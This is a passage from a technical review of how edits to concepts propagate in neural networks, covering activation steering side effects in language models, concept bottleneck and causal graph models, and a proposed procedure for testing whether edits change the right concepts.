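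In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours affected 67 behaviours in three language models. Between a third and a half of the pairs showed a reliable side effect. When two behaviours reliably affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of pairs. For example, steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't predict opposite signs, and even its best version explained only 23% of the variation in side effects.

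Opposite signs don't prove that later layers are responsible. In the two-probe example, the spillover is symmetric because the edit moves along the same direction that the probe reads. Ong and colleagues' steering directions differ from their probes' directions, and that alone can make the two effects unequal. Their forecasts are stronger evidence. They used only ordinary text to learn a map from activations at the steered layer to activations four or five layers later, then used the map to carry each steering direction forward. They ranked the side effects more accurately with the map than without it in all six comparisons. For the 10% of effects that the map predicted to be largest, the predicted sign was correct 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign.

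Ong and colleagues also cite Bhandari and colleagues, who found that making steering vectors orthogonal didn't stop personality traits from interfering with one another. We would expect this if later layers reconnect concepts that the edit separated.

### Emotions that move together

Later layers can also cancel an edit. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rate them after each sentence on six emotions, including happiness, sadness and anger. Adding a probe's direction at one layer had little effect, which they attribute to later layers correcting the change. Adding directions across seven layers worked, as did a single-layer edit using a difference in means (the average activation on texts with a concept minus the average on texts without it). The difference-in-means edit affected other emotions less than the probe directions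 did, but it also changed the target emotion less.

Steering towards sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Bigelow and colleagues mapped the emotions using the model's own ratings and found that steering spilled over more between emotions that were closer together. The correlation between distance and spillover was .65 for emotions (about 42% of the variation in spillover) and .42 for story themes (about 18%).

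The true figures for spillover may be lower, because the reported ones may include each concept's effect on itself. Six concepts make 30 ordered pairs, or 36 with these self-effects, and the reported p-value for themes, .01, fits 36 pairs better under an ordinary two-sided test. Including self-effects would strengthen the correlation, because they combine a distance of zero with a large effect.

Distance also doesn't show whether the spillover is wanted. If a reader corrects the model for underestimating how sad a story is, a higher anger rating may be reasonable too, since sad stories often contain angry characters. That increase may not be reasonable when an author asks for a sadder version of a calm story, but the map predicts the same movement in both cases.

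### Parents and children in mathematics

Emotions have no agreed definitions, so it is hard to say which changes should follow from which. Mathematical concepts have stricter definitions. Every abelian group is a group, but many groups aren't abelian, so switching on "abelian group" must also switch on "group", but not the reverse, as with warblers and birds.

*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, end of November 2026) tested whether concept directions respect such relations. The steering experiment used two language models and twelve pairs of concepts, each with a general concept (the parent) and a special case of it (the child). While a model continued a text about the child, Gangloff added or subtracted the parent's vector at 15 strengths. Gangloff then ran the model on its own text without steering and measured how far each of 136 concepts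 had moved.

The parent moved in the intended direction only within a narrow range of steering strengths. Below that range little changed, and above it the text became incoherent. Even within the range, the parent's median rank among the 136 concepts was only between 17th and 48th, so many other concepts typically moved further than the one Gangloff steered. These low ranks are partly due to the measurement. Even when Gangloff inserted real sentences about the parent into texts, the parent ranked only between 44th and 86th.

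How far the child concept moved depended on how Gangloff built the vectors. Vectors made by subtracting one general collection of mathematical texts share a large common component, which makes even unrelated concepts look alike. Subtracting the average over all concepts removes that component. The table shows the effects, in standard deviations, of adding the parent's vector in the larger model.

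| How the vector was built | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Minus general mathematics | +0.27 | +0.23 |
| Minus the average over all concepts | +0.20 | +0.05 |

Most of the child concept's movement under the first kind of vector disappeared when the common component was removed, so it is weak evidence of how the two concepts are related. With those vectors alone, one could easily mistake the movement for the edit propagating from parent to child.

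The experiment adds only the parent's vector, and the definitions don't require that edit to change the child. Gangloff tested the other direction, from child to parent, by comparing the vectors in the same two models and two others. If the vectors reflected the definitions, texts about a child should score higher on its parent, or on a more distant ancestor, than texts about that ancestor score on the child. This held for 54–59% of the pairs, which is not reliably above chance. The vectors did reflect how close two concepts were, but simple word counts of the texts did so at least as well.

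The two steered models nevertheless contain the one-way relation. A probe trained on statements such as "x is a group" distinguished true ones from near misses, where x belongs to the parent but not to the child, with a score of about 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.98 in the larger (0.5 is chance). A vector built from questions about particular objects also captured much of the relation. The usual way of building a concept's direction discards this information. However, reading a relation from a vector doesn't show that adding the vector would change the right concepts.

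### Imposing a rule from outside

If the geometry can't supply the right changes, a separate model of the concepts could. The probe-guided edit can use one because the list c′ can hold any values. For smoking, the program could fill in the value given by a covariance model or a causal graph instead of copying the old prediction.

Suppose the two probes start at the population rates from the smoking example, 0.30 for smoking and 0.31 for yellow fingers, and the user raises yellow fingers to 0.95.

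| Rule for smoking | Smoking after the edit | Change to the activations |
|---|---|---|
| None (shortest step) | 0.80 | (2.25, 3.00) |
| Someone has seen yellow fingers (conditioning) | 0.77 | (2.08, 3.12) |
| Someone dyes the fingers (do-operator) | 0.30 | (0, 4.68) |

With these invented numbers, the shortest step happens to be nearly right for a correction but badly wrong for dye, where leaving smoking unchanged takes a step about 25% longer.

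A covariance rule could also enter through the distance term. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the layer's activations across many photographs, and measure the length of a step δ as δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, which makes movements cheap in directions where activations often vary together. The shortest step that raises smoking by t then raises yellow fingers by

t × Cov(yellow fingers, smoking) / Var(smoking),

where both quantities refer to the probes' readings. This is the SCBM's rule for a single edited concept. If the two activations in the example each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5, raising smoking by 2 raises yellow fingers by 2, up from 1.2. If their covariance is −0.75, the readings are uncorrelated, and the shortest step becomes (2, −1.5), which leaves yellow fingers alone.

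This version works only for corrections, because it spreads an edit from effects to causes as readily as from causes to effects. It is also cruder than a per-input SCBM, because Σ describes how activations vary across photographs, not the remaining uncertainty about a single photograph. Pan and colleagues describe COAST, a method by Nguyen and colleagues that reweights the distance for the opposite purpose, to reduce the collateral movement of a steering direction.

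Nobody appears to have published a test of either idea on an ordinary network, though two methods come close. CREAM, the model in which Kalampalikis and colleagues let an expert choose the links, reconstructs the activations just before its concept layer and runs them forward again. This works because its connections keep each concept's latent numbers separate. Kalampalikis and colleagues point out that in a fully connected layer, the reconstructed activations would encode all the later concepts jointly. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) applies a causal graph to an image generator. A model that handles both images and text works out new states for the edited concept's descendants, and the method then guides the generator towards written descriptions of those states. The graph influences the generator through these descriptions, without a probe or a requested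 list of readings.

Applying it to a probe-guided edit could make the network count the same link twice. This could happen if later layers already compute yellow fingers from smoking and the edit also raises yellow fingers at the hidden layer. The later layers would probably need retraining too, because the procedure of Laguna and colleagues trains them on edits meant to keep untouched concepts at their old values.

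## Testing whether the right concepts changed

Most papers evaluate propagation by plotting accuracy after successive corrections. As with the SCBM's concept curves, the plot shows only the net change, so accuracy can rise even when propagation makes some correct values wrong.

### Fixes and breakages

Suppose a model's value for "yellow crown" is right in 70 of 100 photographs. A user corrects the primary colour in each one, and the model propagates the correction to the crown value. This fixes 25 of the 30 wrong crown values and breaks 8 of the 70 right ones, so accuracy rises to 87%. Now suppose the model is used in a region where the correlation between body and crown colour is reversed, so birds with yellow bodies usually have dark crowns. The model again starts with 70 right values, but propagation fixes only 5 and breaks 25, so accuracy falls to 50%.

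| | Fixed | Broken | Still right | Still wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation as in training | 25 | 8 | 62 | 5 | 87% |
| Correlation reversed | 5 | 25 | 45 | 25 | 50% |

A model that fixed 17 values and broke none would also score 87%. Most users would prefer that model, because they have little reason to recheck values that were right before the edit. Researchers should therefore report fixes and breakages separately for each untouched concept, along with how many values were wrong to begin with.

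The starting accuracy matters because only wrong values can be fixed and only right ones can be broken. If a is the share of values that are right before the edit, f the share of wrong values that propagation fixes, and b the share of right values that it breaks, accuracy changes by

(1 − a) × f − a × b.

With the training correlation, f is 25/30 (83%) and b is 8/70 (11%), for a gain of 17 points. In a model that started at 95% accuracy, the same rates would fix about 4 values in 100 and break about 11, so accuracy would fall to 88%. A more accurate model would probably also have a lower breakage rate, since confident predictions are harder to overturn, but that needs to be measured. For example, the gain Dominici and colleagues found on disturbed photographs may not carry over to clear ones.

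Counting fixes and breakages misses probability changes that don't cross 0.5. If an edit wrongly raises a concept's probability from 0.10 to 0.45, the concept still counts as absent, but a label predictor that uses probabilities receives a very different number. A test should therefore also record how far each probability moved.

Label accuracy is a poor substitute for these measurements. Skirzyński and colleagues built a dataset of fictional robots and set the rule that determines a robot's type from its body parts. In one test, the concept list covered only six of the ten foot shapes. After a program had corrected every listed concept, a standard CBM correctly classified 92% of the robots with familiar feet, but only 77% of those with unfamiliar feet. The remaining errors came largely from concepts missing from the list, which no change to the listed concepts could supply.

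### Checking the answer key

A count of fixes is reliable only if the labels are correct, and majority voting within each species makes some of the bird labels wrong. Shin and colleagues point out that most black terns in the dataset have black underparts but a few have white ones. If propagation changed the underparts concept from white to black for one of those few, a test using the majority labels would count a fix, even though the photograph shows white underparts.

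Concepts that the annotators couldn't see cause another problem, because researchers often set them to 0, as if they were absent. Shin and colleagues tested this practice on photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly. Corrections should have had no effect, but the label error rose to more than seven times its starting value because the program changed the model's predictions of wing colour for birds whose wings were out of sight.

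### When correlations change

A model can look good on ordinary test data because that data has the same correlations as the training data. De Felice and colleagues tested their causal graph model, C2BM, by reversing one of these correlations. All the odd digits were green in the training images, and all the even digits were green in the test images. The algorithm that built C2BM's graph had linked colour to parity (whether a digit is odd or even), but a language model removed the link.

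Before any edit, every model relied on colour and did badly. De Felice and colleagues found that C2BM reached about 90% accuracy on parity after a program corrected the digit, the largest improvement of any model. This is good evidence that removing a spurious link can make corrections more useful. But the digit completely determines parity, so the errors in the remaining 10% of cases need an explanation. Colour may still have affected how C2BM used the digit, because the model calculates the weight of each link from the image.

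Correcting the colour, by contrast, didn't change parity accuracy in any model. This result doesn't rule out collateral changes, because the models had probably read the colour correctly and already inferred the wrong parity from it, leaving few correct parity predictions for the edit to break. A more sensitive test would edit the colour only on images whose parity the model got right.

Chen and Zhao changed the images in other ways to test their CNPC, which mixes an image network's predictions with those of a causal graph. On upside-down images, the CNPC led the next-best model by 23 percentage points on pairs of digits after one correction, and by 24 points on faces after two. It also did best after corrections when an adversarial attack had altered the images, although they left the SCBM out of that test because the attack doesn't work on its sampling step. Chen and Zhao also gave each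 digit its own colour in training, then reversed the list of colours for testing. Concept accuracy before any correction fell from over 92% to below 40%, but the CNPC again did best once the program began correcting digits.

These changes all damage the evidence from the image but leave the links between the scored concepts intact. Because the second digit is usually one higher than the first, a program given only the first digit could get 80% of the sums right. The large leads therefore show that propagation helps when the input is unreliable and the links still hold.

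Suppose instead that the images were clear but the second digit was now usually one lower than the first. With the graph weight of 0.9 that Chen and Zhao used for altered images, the CNPC would still almost always predict that the second digit is one higher, and be right about 2% of the time. A test of propagation needs both kinds of shift, because a method that does well on one may fail on the other.

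On ordinary data, all the models performed similarly on three of the four datasets, with the CNPC slightly ahead on two and C2BM on the third. On the fourth, the digit pairs, the CNPC led after every number of corrections, but the researchers had built a strong link into that dataset for it to use. Given the formula for fixes and breakages, we would expect small differences when a model starts with few wrong values.

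### The causal concept effect

For a hypothetical change, a tester can measure how strongly one concept affects another inside the model. The causal concept effect of A on B is the average difference in the model's prediction for B when a program sets A to 1 instead of 0:

P(B | do(A = 1)) − P(B | do(A = 0)).

In the earlier example, smoking causes bronchitis and bronchitis causes a cough. The probability of a cough is 0.52 for someone made to smoke and 0.24 for someone prevented from smoking, so the effect of smoking on coughing is 0.28. The effect of yellow fingers on lung cancer should be 0, but a model that treats every edit as evidence would give 0.159 − 0.036 = 0.12.

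The blocking test checks whether a user can cut off such an effect. The tester fixes the concepts that lie between A and B, then again sets A to 1 and to 0. If we fix bronchitis at 1, the probability of a cough is 0.80 whether or not the patient smokes, so the effect falls from 0.28 to 0. The residual effect (the effect after blocking divided by the effect before) is 0%.

Dominici and colleagues ran this test on four datasets. The residual effect was 0% on all four for their Causal Concept Graph Models and about 98–100% for standard CBMs. In concept embedding models, which represent each concept as a list of numbers instead of a single value, blocking sometimes increased the effect, to as much as 106% of its original size.

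De Felice and colleagues tested models on a made-up hiring decision based on photographs of faces. An actor needs a pointy nose for a role, but the hiring manager also favours attractive applicants. In the labels they created, attractiveness affects whether an applicant counts as "qualified", which in turn affects whether they "should be hired". After they fixed "qualified", the measured effect of attractiveness on hiring was 0.0% in C2BM. It fell from 30.9% to 14.8% in the SCBM, and rose from 12.3% to 21.9% in a CBM with a linear label predictor.

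These differences follow from how the models are built. In a graph model, if every path from smoking to cough goes through bronchitis, fixing bronchitis makes smoking's effect on cough exactly 0, whether or not the graph is right. In a CBM, every concept feeds directly into the label, so fixing one concept can't block another's effect on the label.

A model can score 0% even if its graph is wrong about the real causes. Dominici and colleagues tested two models of the face photographs, one with a learned graph and one with a graph from a causal discovery algorithm. Both scored 0%, although the arrow between attractiveness and lipstick points in opposite directions in the two graphs, and at most one direction can match the real causes.

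A residual of 0% is sometimes the wrong answer. Suppose smoking also irritates the throat directly, so that 90% of smokers with bronchitis have a cough, compared with 80% of non-smokers with bronchitis. The total effect of smoking on coughing is then 0.34. Fixing bronchitis at 1 leaves an effect of 0.10, a residual of 29%. A model whose graph lacks the direct arrow from smoking to coughing would have a residual of 0%, which is a perfect score on the blocking test but the wrong answer about the patient.

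The blocking test also measures only the effect of the concept's named value. Setting "attractive" to 0 doesn't change the photograph, which C2BM still uses to calculate the weights for "should be hired". The applicant's looks could therefore influence the decision even when the measured effect is 0.0%. To check for this, a tester could fix "qualified" and "pointy nose" at the same values for many photographs, then see whether the model still favours attractive applicants.

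### Which edits to make and which concepts to score

De Felice and colleagues say that correcting concepts from the top of the causal graph down is the only order that matches cause and effect in the world. But their test scores only the concepts below the edit, so it leaves out most of the cases where the methods disagree.

The smoking example shows why. If the model has no other information about the patient, the probability of smoking before any edit is 0.30 and that of bronchitis is 0.32.

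| Edit | Untouched concept | Right answer for a correction | Right answer for a hypothetical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking set to 1 | Bronchitis | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Smoking set to 1 | Cough | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Cough set to 1 | Bronchitis | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Cough set to 1 | Smoking | 0.48 | 0.30 |

A model that treats every edit as evidence and one that treats every edit as a do-intervention get the same score on a test that edits only smoking. Editing the cough distinguishes them, but when researchers score only downstream concepts, changing a cause such as smoking doesn't directly affect a model's score.

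The source of the graph matters too. When the true graph was unavailable, De Felice and colleagues chose the order of corrections and the concepts to score using the graph that their own method, C2BM, had produced. If that graph wrongly places a concept upstream of the corrected one, C2BM won't update that concept after the correction, and the test won't count this as an error.

Some models don't predict every concept. C2BM computes only the concepts that lead to the label, so it has no value for the x-ray result in the lung disease data. Chen and Zhao therefore didn't report its average concept accuracy on that dataset. A comparison limited to the concepts that all models share would be fair to C2BM, but it wouldn't help a doctor who wants to know how a correction changes the expected x-ray.

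The choice of scored concepts also affects how well the curves test the criticism by De Felice and colleagues that the SCBM changes concepts through spurious correlations. The criticism is plausible, but the SCBM could also perform worse than C2BM because it shifts the edited logit too far or estimates a genuine link badly. The curves also leave out many of the concepts that a spurious correlation might wrongly change, because those concepts aren't downstream of the edit.

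One could test the criticism more directly with two concepts that are correlated in training but unrelated in the test data. A program would correct one concept and count how often that broke the other, then repeat the edit with the covariance between them set to 0. If the breakages disappeared, the spurious correlation would be responsible. The coloured digits come close to such a test, but the models were mostly wrong about parity before the edit.

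### When users make mistakes

Most of these experiments use a program that always supplies the true value, but people are less reliable. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, studied 705 people who judged either whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, or which of two species the sparrows in photographs belonged to. The table describes the participants who could see six concepts from a standard CBM and switch each one on or off.

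| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concept values that users edited | 22% | 33% |
| Right concept values that users edited | 9% | 5% |
| Users who never edited anything | 36% | 35% |
| Users' accuracy on items they edited | 82% | 88% |
| Users' accuracy on items they didn't edit | 83% | 79% |

Users were more likely to edit wrong values than right ones. But a good model has many more right values, so even a low rate of mistaken edits can spoil a lot of values. Suppose 90 of 100 concept values are right. At the edit rates for sparrows, users would correct about 3 wrong values and spoil 4 or 5 right ones. At the rates for emails, they would correct about 2 and spoil 8. Some of the "mistakes" on emails may be reasonable disagreements, since concepts such as "time pressure" are partly a matter of opinion. For the sparrows, by contrast, Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which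 all six features were visible and checked the labels by hand.

In a standard CBM, a mistaken edit changes one concept value and possibly the label, but in a model that propagates edits, it can also change other concepts. In the earlier example with a photograph of a patient's face, a user who wrongly changed "yellow fingers" to 1 would raise the model's probability of lung cancer from 0.029 to 0.073. The model would have processed the edit properly, but the user gave it false evidence.

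Propagation also spreads true corrections, so it may still be worthwhile overall. In Park's experiment on the bird photographs, the SCBM lost its lead in label accuracy over a standard CBM when a fifth of the answers were wrong. Park chose the wrong answers at random, whereas people tend to make mistakes on concepts that are hard to judge.

The robot experiments suggest that this difference matters. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert that was right 80% of the time on every concept with a language model that was right about 80% of the time overall. Corrections from the expert gave a standard CBM 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections gave, while those from the language model gave only 11%. The language model did no better than chance at identifying whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped the two sources'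 answers about knees, the sizes of the improvements switched too.

Skirzyński and colleagues also ran a control in which they set each concept to the model's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. This adds no new information, but in models trained on automatically generated concepts, it lowered accuracy about as much as true corrections did. Those models had relied on extra information in the exact probabilities, which any edit removes. In models that propagate edits, other tests could use this control to measure how far the untouched concepts move when a user only confirms a prediction.

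### A test procedure

The following order puts the tests with known answers first, so that a tester can find basic faults before interpreting results on real photographs.

1. **List the expected changes.** For each edit, state whether it is a correction or a hypothetical change, and write down which untouched concepts must change, which may change and which must stay.

2. **Generate data with a known answer.** Draw patients from a causal model such as the one for smoking, bronchitis and cough, and give the network a noisy reading of each concept with a known error rate. Suppose each reading is right 80% of the time and all three are negative for one patient. The probability of bronchitis is then 0.03. If a user corrects "cough" to 1, it should rise to 0.39, but if the user asks what would happen if someone made the patient cough, it should stay at 0.03.

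3. **Edit in both directions.** Edit each cause and check its effects, then edit each effect and check its causes. Change one concept at a time before trying combinations, and score every untouched concept, including those that the model's graph treats as unrelated.

4. **Compare with propagation switched off.** Make the same edit with and without propagation, and count the fixes and breakages. Report the number of cases too, since 8 breakages among 70 right values are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 21%. For hypothetical changes, compare the new probabilities with the calculated answers.

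5. **Confirm what the model already predicts.** Set concepts to the model's own rounded answers and record any movement in the others. Large movements suggest that the model is responding to the act of editing more than to the information in the edit.

6. **Change the links and the inputs separately.** Reverse one correlation while keeping the inputs clear, then restore it and make the inputs noisy. Report the two results side by side, using the same settings for both unless the model can detect for itself which situation it is in.

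7. **Add mistaken edits.** Start with rates like those of Bogani and colleagues' users, and concentrate the mistakes on concepts that people find difficult. Count the untouched concepts that each mistake breaks, as well as the wrong labels.

8. **Move to real data.** Have people check the concept labels of individual photographs, with a separate answer for "not visible". These labels are enough to score corrections. Scoring a hypothetical change takes photographs from before and after someone made the change, such as the same face with and without lipstick.
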